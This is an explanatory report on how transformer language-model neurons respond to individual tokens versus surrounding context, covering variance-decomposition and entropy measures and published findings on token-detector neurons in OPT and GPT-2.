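# Token and context selectivity of neurons in language models, and their responses to related words

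## Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one piece at a time. Most current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and the hidden units of that block are its *neurons*. A neuron outputs one number, its *activation*, at every position in a text, and it "fires" where that number is high. To find out what a neuron does, researchers often start by collecting the texts where it fires most strongly and looking for what those texts share.

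Sometimes the common element is a word. A neuron that peaks on "dog" invites the label "dog". But the activation may depend on the word at that position, on the text before it, or on some mixture, and the label hides the difference. The trouble becomes plain when the same neuron fires on "leash" or "kennel" in a text with no dog in it. Working out what such a neuron responds to takes some machinery, and one sentence is enough to show most of it: *The dog pulled on its leash.*

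### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with an identifying number. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) explains that a token may be a complete word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment with a space attached. A common method for building the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture credits to Sennrich and colleagues. It starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a collection of documents, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. In the notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, "undoubtedly" is one token and "beeaaaach" is split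 into several.

In the Columbia notes, a piece of text with a space in front and the same piece without one are different vocabulary entries. So "dog" in mid-sentence and "dog" straight after a quotation mark can be two tokens, and "Dog" and "dogs" may be different tokens too. A neuron that detects the word has to respond to several of these tokens, because a neuron that responds to only one can miss many occurrences of the word.

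The identifying number only selects a row in a learned table, so tokens with nearby numbers need not have related meanings. In Svozil's example, 7193 is no closer in meaning to 7194 than to 20. The selected row is the token's *embedding*, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Every occurrence of a token starts from the same row, so "bank" near "loan" and "bank" near "river" begin as the same vector, apart from whatever the model adds to mark position.

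*Attention* is the step that makes them differ. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a stripped-down version, in which the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and at every earlier one:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when $x_j$ is similar to $x_i$. The dot product of the two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures this similarity, and a function called softmax rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The real mechanism first multiplies each vector by learned matrices, so that the dot product can measure something more useful than plain similarity, and it runs many such "heads" in parallel. At "leash", one head might put most of its weight on "dog", and the vector at "leash" would then contain some information about "dog".

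In a left-to-right model, the sum includes only the current position and earlier ones. The vector at "leash" can therefore include information from "dog", but not the reverse. This remains true in deeper layers because every earlier position follows the same rule. A neuron's activation at a given position can thus depend on any earlier token but not on later ones. Bidirectional models such as BERT use tokens from both sides, so findings about their neurons need to be treated separately.

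### What one neuron computes

Attention adds to the vector at each position and leaves the old contents in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the standard layer as two additions, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The running total that passes from layer to layer is the *residual stream*. The order of the two additions settles a point that is easy to get wrong. One might expect the first MLP block, sitting just above the embeddings, to work on bare tokens, with context arriving further up. But its input is $h'$, and by then the first attention block has already mixed in the earlier tokens. A first-layer neuron may still behave as though only the current token counted. Nothing in the architecture forces it to. (A design that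 fed the same $h$ to both blocks side by side would be another matter: its first MLP would get the embedding and no context.)

The MLP block then treats each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. If $x$ is the vector at the current position, a neuron computes

$$\text{activation} = f(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ is the neuron's *input weights*, a vector with as many entries as $x$, and $b$ is a single number that sets how easily the neuron switches on. The function $f$ is a nonlinearity. In the original transformer it was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The input weights define a direction, and the further $x$ extends along it, the higher the activation.

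A neuron's input is therefore a vector rather than a word. In the first layer, ignoring normalisation, this vector is $x = e + c$, where $e$ is the current token's embedding and $c$ is what attention added, so $w \cdot x = w \cdot e + w \cdot c$. Suppose the embedding of "leash" contributes 4 and the earlier text contributes 3. With $b = -5$, neither is enough alone, and the neuron fires (at 2) only when "leash" appears in that kind of text. With $b = -2$, either is enough. The numbers are invented, and $c$ also includes some contribution from the current token, so the split between token and context is not exact. The example still shows how one formula can produce a neuron that depends on the token, on the context, or on both together.

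Each neuron also has a second vector, its *output weights*. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, so a neuron's output weights can raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called the input weights "keys" and the output weights "values". The key matches a pattern in the text so far, and the value is what the neuron adds to the stream in response. They recorded one activation per prefix, so "I love dogs" yields three numbers for each neuron, one each for "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Their 16-layer model, small by current standards, had vectors of length 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 neurons in all. *Transformer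 Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this ratio of four neurons per dimension of the stream as typical.

Many recent models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use *gated* neurons, which have two input vectors and compute their activation as a product: $\text{activation} = g(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that this activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. When it is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream.

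### Shared neurons, and ways to study them

Many neurons respond to more than one concept, which makes them harder to label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a neuron is *polysemantic*. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) limits the term to neurons that fire for many *unrelated* features. By that definition, a neuron that fires on "dog", "leash" and "kennel" is not obviously polysemantic, because one idea could cover all of them. If it also fires on date formats, it almost certainly is. Barez and colleagues also want causal evidence that changing the neuron's activation alters the model's behaviour for both concepts being considered.

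The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a team at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data and found that a network could fit five features into two dimensions when each feature was rarely active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a simpler example in which one neuron represents red, another represents blue, and purple is represented by (1, 1), with both neurons active. The neuron labelled "red" therefore also fires on purple.

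When the directions of two features overlap, reading one also picks up part of the other. Svozil shows this for a state $h = au + bv$ that holds two features along unit directions $u$ and $v$. Reading the first feature gives $u \cdot h = a + b\,(u \cdot v)$, where the second term is interference from the second feature. With $k$ features of similar strength active in $d$ dimensions, along random-like directions, the typical interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the signal. In 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly a tenth for 40 active features and nearly a third for 400. Superposition therefore suits rare features, which are seldom active at the same time. Whether superposition is what makes neurons polysemantic in large language models is still an open question. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons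 for every feature to have its own.

A record of activations shows when a neuron fires, but not whether the model uses the result. Researchers test this by *ablation*, replacing the neuron's activation with zero, or with a fixed value such as its average, and measuring how much the model's performance drops. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), which uses "neuron" more broadly for any single output dimension in a network, identifies the main difficulty. If a group of neurons carries a concept jointly, finding the group would require ablating every combination. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has more than two billion pairs of neurons, and many more triples. If ablating one "dog" neuron changes little, the model may not use that neuron, or other neurons may serve the same function.

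A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a separate network that takes a vector $h$ of the model's activations, for instance the output of an MLP block, and rebuilds it from a few directions out of a large learned set. Its encoder turns $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the directions in those proportions to give a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

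$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each learned direction is an *SAE feature*. The set is usually several times larger than the number of dimensions in $h$, so concepts that had to share neurons at least have room to separate. An SAE feature has an activation at every token, just as a neuron does, and one that looks like "dog" can fire on "leash" too.

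### A "dog" neuron without a dog

A neuron labeled "dog" might fire on "leash" and "kennel" in a new text, *She hung the leash on a hook beside the kennel.* The neuron's *headword* is the word that names its supposed concept, in this case "dog". Saying that the neuron fires without its headword could mean two different things.

On one reading, the neuron fires on words related to "dog" in texts that don't contain the headword "dog" itself. It may well fire on "dog" too, wherever that word appears. Geva and colleagues found a similar case when they asked graduate students to name the patterns in the 25 prefixes that most activated each of 160 neurons. One neuron in the top layer was described as "TV shows", and its strongest prefixes included "Time shifting viewing added 57 percent to the episode's", which contains neither "TV" nor "show". This is a mild case, because the description names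 a topic and nobody had claimed that the neuron detects the words "TV" and "show".

On the other reading, the neuron does not activate on the headword itself. Given *The dog pulled on its leash*, it outputs zero at "dog", where its label would lead us to expect a peak, and a high number at "leash". Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that comes close to this. Its output weights promote "well" as the next token, and in a sample of 20 million tokens its highest activation was on "Oh", just before an actual "well". If we labeled this neuron "well", its peak would come one token before the labeled word. However, a peak on "Oh" doesn't prove that the neuron is inactive on "well", and the label describes what the neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it.

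The kennel sentence cannot distinguish between the two readings because it does not contain "dog". That requires a second text with "dog" in it and the neuron's activation at that token. Suppose neurons A and B both output 3 on "leash" in the kennel sentence, but at "dog" in *The dog pulled on its leash* neuron A outputs 6 and neuron B outputs 0. Neuron A could still be a dog neuron that also responds to related words. Neuron B does not detect the word "dog" in that sentence, whatever its label, so an explanation that suits A, such as "leash" being close in meaning to "dog", may not suit B. The second text must also have "dog" before "leash" if "dog" is to affect the activation at "leash". In *The leash slipped off the dog*, a left-to-right model has not yet reached "dog" when it processes "leash".

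## What token selectivity and context selectivity mean, and how to measure them

In a left-to-right model, a neuron's activation at a given position is a deterministic function $a(t, c)$ of the token $t$ at that position and the text $c$ before it. *Token selectivity* is the degree to which $a$ depends on $t$. *Context selectivity* is the degree to which $a$ changes with $c$ when $t$ is fixed. A test for context selectivity must therefore compare the neuron's activations on the same token, such as "leash", in different texts.

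A neuron that fires on "leash" only in texts about pets has both token selectivity and context selectivity, and is called a *token-in-context neuron*. A neuron that outputs the same number everywhere has neither.

*Neuron to Graph* (2023) measures context selectivity almost exactly as it is defined. It keeps one token in place, removes the tokens before it step by step, and records the activation at the kept token each time. On average, across 100 neurons per layer, neurons in later layers needed much more of the earlier text to fire. The activations of single neurons tended to change in jumps. One neuron in layer 4 spiked wherever the remaining text reached an occurrence of "idae", the ending of zoological family names.

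### Sense, position and the next token

Word-sense selectivity is narrower than context selectivity. It also compares a neuron's activations on the same word in different contexts, but it groups those contexts by the word's meaning. For example, a sense-selective neuron fires on "bank" near "loan" but not near "river". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measures this with a Sense Selectivity Index, the difference between a neuron's average activations on two senses of a word, in standard deviations. A sense-selective neuron is always context-selective, but the reverse isn't always true. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found a first-layer neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Such a neuron's activation on "bank" could vary a good deal without tracking the word's meaning.

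A token's position is the length of the text before it plus one, so position counts as context in $a(t, c)$. But a neuron that fires only on the first few tokens of any document is not responding to what the document is about. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) therefore measures position selectivity separately, as the mutual information between whether the neuron is active and which of 2,048 positions the token occupies. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the neuron fires equally often at every position, and the study classes a neuron as positional when the value exceeds 0.05.

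A neuron cannot strictly depend on the *next* token, since the model has not read it yet, but it can fire where the text so far makes a certain token likely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 29 that fires before forms of the verb "be", whatever the language. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, report that some late neurons have output weights that lower the scores of a set of tokens, such as years, yet activate far more often when the next token is a year. Their explanation is that the neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. In this report's terms, all these neurons are selective for the current token, the context or both, but are labelled by the predicted token.

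Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that depend on the *previous* token, mostly in layers 4 to 6 of a GPT-2 model. One fires approximately if and only if the previous token contains a comma. It is context-selective by the definition above, although it behaves like a token detector delayed by one token. "Context" can therefore mean anything from a single comma to the topic of a whole document, and a high score for context selectivity does not show which of these a neuron responds to.

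### Splitting the variance

The definitions speak of degrees, and variance gives a way to put numbers on them. Record a neuron's activation at many positions, group the records by token, and apply the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[a \mid \text{token}]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid \text{token})\big]$$

Here $E[a \mid \text{token}]$ is the neuron's average activation over all occurrences of one token. The variance of these averages, weighted by token frequency, is the part of the neuron's variance explained by the token. $\mathrm{Var}(a \mid \text{token})$ is the variance among occurrences of one token, and its average over tokens is the part that remains when the token is fixed. Because the activation depends only on $t$ and $c$, the remainder must come from the context.

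The equation is exact because each activation equals its token's average plus a deviation, and each token's deviations sum to zero, so the cross term is zero. Dividing the two parts by $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ gives shares that sum to one. The token share is the fraction of the variance that a lookup table of token averages would explain.

Gurnee and colleagues used a coarser version of the same idea to sort neurons automatically. They took a yes/no label $y$ for every token in the data ("is it all capitals?", "does it contain a digit?") and computed

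$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(a \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(a \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(a)}$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with the answer yes. The numerator is the variance left over once the label is known, so the whole expression is the share that the label explains. If the label depends only on the current token, this share can never exceed the full token share, since the token itself carries at least as much information as a yes or no about it.

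A small invented example shows how the parts behave. Take two tokens, "leash" and "the", and two texts, one about pets and one about finance, and let all four combinations be equally frequent. (The three neurons below are new ones, and have nothing to do with the pair in the kennel example.)

| Neuron | "leash", pets | "leash", finance | "the", pets | "the", finance | Total variance | From token | From context | From interaction |
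|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A averages 4 on "leash" and 0 on "the". The variance of those two averages is 4, which is the neuron's total variance. Neuron B averages 2 on both tokens, so the variance of its averages is zero and all of its variance is within each token.

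Neuron C averages 2 on "leash" and 0 on "the", so its token averages have variance 1. Within "leash", its values are 4 in the pets text and 0 in the finance text, with variance 4. Within "the", both values are 0, with variance 0. The average variance within a token is therefore 2, and the formula divides C's variance into 1 between tokens and 2 within them. Averaging by text instead gives 2 for pets and 0 for finance, again with variance 1, so context on its own accounts for 1 of the 2 within tokens. The remaining 1 is the *interaction*, the part that no sum of a token effect and a context effect can reproduce. The best such sum would output 3, 1, 1 and −1 in the four cases, while C outputs 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the sum misses by 1 every time.

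Statisticians call the three-way version the functional ANOVA decomposition, and others already apply it to language models. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits activation vectors into a mean, additive terms and interaction terms, which sum exactly to the original vector. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses the current token and the task as its two factors and reports the interaction's share of the explained variance. For neuron C, that share would be a third.

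The share of C due to the token depends on how the interaction is counted. It is one third if only the token's separate effect counts, and two thirds if the interaction counts too, since the interaction needs the token as much as the context. The two-part formula includes the interaction in the context's share, while grouping by context first would include it in the token's share. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue for the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing a team's output among its members. Here it splits the interaction equally, giving token and context one half each. All of these answers are valid, so a reported "token share" means little unless the reader knows which convention was used.

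The interaction can also have a simple source in the network. In the earlier example of a neuron's formula, the embedding of "leash" contributed 4 and the earlier text contributed 3. Before the nonlinearity these add up, so the token has 64% of the variance, the context has 36%, and there is no interaction. With $b = -5$ and a ReLU, the neuron behaves like neuron C at half the height, and the token, context and interaction each have one third of the variance. With $b = -2$ the outputs are 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the shares are roughly 64% for the token, 29% for the context and 7% for the interaction. Changing only the threshold can therefore turn a mostly additive neuron into a token-in-context neuron.

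The shares depend on the text as well as the neuron. Suppose "leash" makes up 1% of the tokens instead of half, and is still equally common in both texts. Neuron C computes what it did before, but now about half of its variance comes from the token, about half from the interaction, and only half a percent from the context by itself. Shares measured on different collections of text are therefore hard to compare.

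### When token and context go together

So far the example has relied on an unrealistic assumption, that "leash" is as common in the finance text as in the pet text. In natural text, "leash" hardly ever appears in finance. If we remove that case from the table, neurons A and C both output 4, 0 and 0 in the remaining three. However much text we examine, we then can't distinguish a neuron that detects "leash" anywhere from one that detects it only in pet texts. If the second token were a word like "dividend", which hardly ever appears in pet texts, only two cases would be left. Neuron B would then also be indistinguishable from A and C, and all three would look purely token-selective.

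Owen and Prieur discuss this three-case pattern in general form, as the simplest distribution with a "hole" in it. The usual way to measure an input's importance is to hold one input fixed and vary the other, but a hole can prevent the other from varying. They add that extensions of ANOVA to correlated inputs can assign an input negative importance, which is hard to interpret.

Correlation between token and context can make the formula misleading even when every combination appears in the data. Suppose "leash" in pets and "the" in finance each make up 40% of the data, and the two remaining combinations 10% each. Neuron B still outputs 4 throughout the pet text, whatever the token. But because most occurrences of "leash" are now in the pet text, B averages 3.2 on "leash" and 0.8 on "the", and the formula gives the token 36% of the variance. The arithmetic is correct, but B does not depend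 on the token. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) makes the general point that with dependent inputs, the decomposition is no longer unique and the usual indices can no longer be read as percentages of variance explained.

The Shapley rule always returns an answer, and never a negative one. For two inputs it gives the token the share

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[a \mid t]) - \mathrm{Var}(E[a \mid c])}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}\right)$$

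For neuron B in the correlated data, this rule attributes 18% of the variance to the token and 82% to the context. That is closer to the truth, but the token's share should be zero because the token makes no difference to B. When only two combinations of token and context are left, the rule splits the variance equally between token and context for all three neurons, A, B and C. This is a fair way to divide the variance when we don't know which input is responsible, but it doesn't help us find out. According to the 2026 study on reliability, Shapley effects also cannot distinguish a true interaction between the inputs from dependence between them.

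We can fill the empty cell by writing "leash" into a finance text, running the model, and recording the activation. Neuron A then outputs 4 and neuron C outputs 0. But a sentence about a leash is odd in an auditor's report, and the model may process odd text differently from its training text. Cutting the earlier text, as in *Neuron to Graph*, also varies the context while keeping the token fixed. However, it moves the token closer to the start of the input, and a position-selective neuron might respond to that change.

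The "dog" neuron that fires on "leash" needs the same treatment, because leashes and dogs share their texts.

### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Other measures are based on how many tokens in the vocabulary a neuron responds to. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) define two in *TopK Language Models*. Their models are transformers in which most layers keep only the 64 largest entries of the hidden state at each position and set the rest to zero. They call each entry of the hidden state a "neuron", so their neurons are dimensions of the residual stream rather than MLP units, but the formulas work for either.

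*Token entropy* begins with a neuron's summed activation on each token $d$, divided by the number $N$ of tokens in the whole corpus, and turns these values into proportions:

$$\mu_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,d_i = d} a(i), \qquad p_d = \frac{\mu_d}{\sum_{d'} \mu_{d'}}, \qquad H_{\text{token}} = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and reaches its maximum, $\log |V|$, if the activation is spread evenly over a vocabulary of size $|V|$. The formula works only if the averages are zero or positive, since a negative average would give a negative proportion.

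In the 24-layer baseline, which has no such restriction, token entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers, dropped sharply in layers 5 to 7, and rose again to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the restricted models it stayed between 6 and 7, except in the last two layers, which keep all their entries. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 9.4 corresponds to an even spread over about 12,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and 6.5 to an even spread over fewer than 700. Some of the difference between the models is expected, because keeping 64 of 2,048 entries means each dimension is active at only about 3% of positions on average. But a dimension can fire rarely and still have a high token entropy, for example if it is active throughout every text about pets and nowhere else.

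The formula is a limited measure of selectivity because it divides by the size of the corpus rather than the number of times the token occurs, which gives frequent tokens more weight. Suppose "the" is 5% of a corpus, "leash" is 0.001%, and a neuron's average activation is 0.01 on "the" and 4 on "leash". The formula gives "the" more than ten times the weight of "leash", even though the neuron's average activation is 400 times higher on "leash". Dividing by the token's own count would fix this.

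The averaging over contexts is a more serious problem, because no rescaling removes it. In the invented example with four equal cases, neuron B correctly has the maximum entropy for two tokens. But neurons A and C both have a token entropy of 0, even though one fires on every "leash" and the other only on "leash" in pet texts.

*Semantic entropy* is an attempt to measure whether the tokens that excite a neuron belong together in meaning. It has four steps:

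1. Keep the tokens whose average activation exceeds a threshold, set at 70% of the 99.9th percentile of such averages.
2. For every pair of these tokens, compute the cosine similarity of their embeddings (the dot product of the two vectors after scaling both to length one).
3. Weight each pair by the product of the two tokens' frequencies, and sort the pairs into 1,000 bins by similarity.
4. Take the entropy of the result, $H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the weight in bin $i$.

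The baseline scored 4.3 to 4.4 at nearly every layer, while the restricted models scored 3.0 to 3.7, with the wider model lowest. Takahashi and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the neuron responds to a coherent set of meanings. Their steering experiments give this interpretation some support. They chose dimensions with low semantic entropy and labelled them by hand, using the tokens that activated them most on average. They then added a constant to one dimension at a time while the model wrote a story. Raising a "number" dimension filled the story with number words. Raising a "work" dimension produced a passage about a power plant and its engines, which fits the label only loosely.

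However, the definition captures less than its name suggests. The entropy is low when the similarities fall into few bins, whether those bins lie near 1 or near 0. A set of tokens that are all equally unrelated to one another can therefore have lower entropy than a set with some close pairs and some distant ones. "Dog", "puppy", "leash" and "kennel" are plausibly a set of the second kind. This measure also starts by averaging over contexts, so it too would miss the difference between A and C.

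### Words and contexts in whole hidden states

For real text, the most detailed split of this kind comes from Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*. They applied it to hidden states, the full vectors in the residual stream, of six small models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Their factors are the word and its grammatical class. To avoid empty cells, they used only words that occur at least ten times in each of two classes: 78 words that serve as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that serve as both subject and object. For word $i$ in class $c$ they averaged the hidden states over all occurrences and wrote the average as

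$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha$ the effect of the word, $\beta$ the effect of the class, and $\gamma$ the interaction, meaning whatever is particular to "walk" as a verb. What varies among occurrences of one word in one class is the effect of the specific context.

These averages are biased when a token occurs only a few times, because part of the context's influence remains in the average and looks like an effect of the token. If each token occurred only once, even neuron B would appear wholly token-selective. Houghton and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the occurrences into two halves, estimating each effect in both, and multiplying the two estimates, so that noise found in only one half cancels out.

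At the deepest layer, the word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation in a token's hidden state, the class for 1% to 3%, the interaction between the two for 2% to 8%, and the specific context for the remaining 56% to 72%. Within each family of models, the word's share was smaller in larger models. For the noun–verb words, it fell from 36% to 26% in one family and from 22% to 19% in the other. Because a model has to infer class, largely from the context, class and the interaction can be grouped with context, and together the three account for about 62% to 81% of the variation.

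The correlation problem also applies here, though mildly, because "walk" as a noun tends to follow "the" and "walk" as a verb tends to follow "to". The interaction might simply reflect these earlier words. To check this, the study used a linear map, trained on words other than those being tested, to predict the state at one word from the state at the word before. Its predictions accounted for only 8% to 21% of the interaction at the deepest layer. The rest depends on how the model processes the word itself.

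The split of about 30% token and 70% context describes the whole vector, and a typical neuron may not have the same split. The study divided every dimension by its standard deviation, so the vector's token share is close to a plain average of the token shares of its dimensions. That average could be 30% because every dimension is 30% token, or because three in ten dimensions depend only on the token and the other seven only on the context.

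An MLP neuron also responds to the hidden state along the direction of its input weights, not along a single dimension of the state, and the different effects lie in different directions. Houghton and colleagues found that removing the class direction left more than 99% of the word effect intact. A neuron whose input weights align with directions that carry word identity can therefore be almost purely token-selective, even in a layer where most of the variation comes from context. The nonlinearity then changes the shares again, as the two thresholds did in the "leash" example. The study found the same effect in a companion experiment with small networks trained on an artificial language. When the language contained no interaction, ReLU networks still showed a small one in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Purely linear networks cannot create an interaction.

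A neuron's token share also depends on which words are sampled. Seventy-eight forms that all serve as noun and verb are a narrow sample, and the share over running text would also include the large differences between "walk", "the" and a comma. Some published figures look comparable but measure something different. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) applies the law of total variance to SAE features and finds that individual tokens explain roughly 1% to 10% of a feature's variance, but this is variance in which layer the feature is active at, not in how strongly it responds to different tokens.

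## Neurons that detect particular tokens

A *token detector* is a neuron that fires whenever a certain token is at the current position, regardless of the earlier text, and almost never fires otherwise. It is the extreme case of token selectivity. Nearly all the direct evidence for such neurons comes from older models, and most current models use a different kind of neuron.

### How weights produce a detector

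In the first layer, a neuron's input is roughly $e + c$, the current token's embedding plus whatever attention added. A detector for "dog" needs input weights $w$ that point along the embedding of "dog", so that $w \cdot e$ is much larger for that token than for any other. It also needs a negative bias $b$ that cancels everything smaller. Both have to work in every context. If the context contributes anything between $-m$ and $m$, the neuron fires on every "dog" and on nothing else when

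$$w \cdot e_{\text{dog}} - m \;>\; -b \;\ge\; w \cdot e_s + m \quad \text{for every other token } s$$

A suitable $b$ exists only if the contribution of "dog" exceeds that of every other token by more than $2m$. Related tokens are the likeliest to come too close, because their embeddings tend to point in similar directions. Suppose "dog" contributes 10, "dogs" 6, "puppy" 4 and unrelated tokens at most 1, and let $m$ be 1. With a ReLU, these invented numbers give the following outputs:

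| Bias | "dog" | "dogs" | "puppy" | Unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 6 to 8 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 |

With a bias of −8, the neuron detects only one token. With a bias of −3, it fires on "dog" and "dogs" in every context, but whether it fires on "puppy" depends on the earlier text. So a neuron can reliably detect its main token even if its response to related tokens depends on context.

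Detectors can also occur in later layers, because the embedding is still available in the residual stream. But the more the earlier blocks have added to the stream, the larger $m$ is likely to be.

### Detectors in the OPT models

The fullest count of token detectors comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models*, in which Elena Voita, Javier Ferrando and Christoforos Nalmpantis studied OPT, a family of openly available models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so every neuron is either exactly zero or on, and nobody has to choose a threshold. They recorded which neurons were on at each of more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia text, Reddit posts, code and other material. Their test for a detector had three steps:

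1. Keep the neurons for which at most five tokens account for at least 95% of all firings.
2. For each of these neurons, list the tokens that make it fire at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Check that the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings.

The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 detectors by this test, more than the smaller models. These are a small minority of its neurons, since a single layer has over 35,000. Together the detectors covered more than 10,000 tokens, but no layer covered more than about 1,500, and each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers did not. In models of 13 billion parameters and up, detectors were already common in the first layer. In smaller models, their number rose over the early layers and then fell.

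Voita and colleagues looked for detectors in the lower half of each network, where they had also found the "dead" neurons, which never fired in over 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons may detect patterns too rare to appear in the sample, or they may never fire on anything. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with shallow patterns such as individual words. There are few enough of these patterns for a large model to have a separate neuron for many of them, whereas later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons.

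The same test works for sequences. A neuron counts as a trigram detector if at most 50 three-token sequences account for nearly all of its firings and reliably activate it. Larger models also had more trigram detectors, and the number of sequences they covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. These neurons are context-selective by definition, but they need only the previous two tokens as context.

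Earlier studies of output weights focused mostly on the next tokens that neurons promote. Voita and colleagues also looked at the tokens that each detector suppresses, and found that these often included the detector's own triggers. For example, a "weather" detector in layer 5 promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and suppresses "weather" itself. For over 80% of the detectors, the output weights pointed away from the triggering tokens.

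This suppression makes some sense because the residual stream at each position starts as the embedding of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so the current token's signal eventually gets in the way. The detectors seem to subtract that signal instead of leaving later additions to outweigh it. Voita and colleagues describe this as the first known mechanism specialised in removing information from the stream. However, their evidence is the direction of the output weights, and they did not ablate the detectors to see whether the model then starts repeating words. The suppressed tokens also do not always match the triggers. For example, the two tokens that the "weather" detector lowers most are the fragments "bart" and "antry".

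Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter version has no dead neurons, and its neurons do not depend on small sets of tokens. It also normalises its vectors after each attention and MLP block, whereas the others do so before. Voita and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference. If so, a fairly minor design choice can determine whether token detectors appear at all.

### Unigram neurons and the extended embedding

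Gurnee and colleagues came across token detectors while studying which neurons reappear when the same model is trained again from different random starting weights. They used five training runs of GPT-2 at each of two sizes. For every neuron in one run, they correlated its activations over 100 million tokens with those of every neuron in the other four runs, and took the highest correlation in each. Because the best of tens of thousands of candidates will match fairly well by chance, they subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron *universal* if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across the four runs.

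In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or a little over 1%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and about 4% in the smaller GPT-2.

The universal neurons tend to have the properties expected of a detector: large weights, a large negative bias, and an input to the nonlinearity that is usually negative but occasionally very positive. For the remaining neurons, this input roughly follows a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that the most common type of universal neuron was the *unigram neuron*, which fires on one word or word fragment and on almost nothing else. Most unigram neurons are in the first two layers. They may be the most common type partly because several hundred automatic tests did much of the classification, and a test for "contains a digit" is easier to write than a test for a topic.

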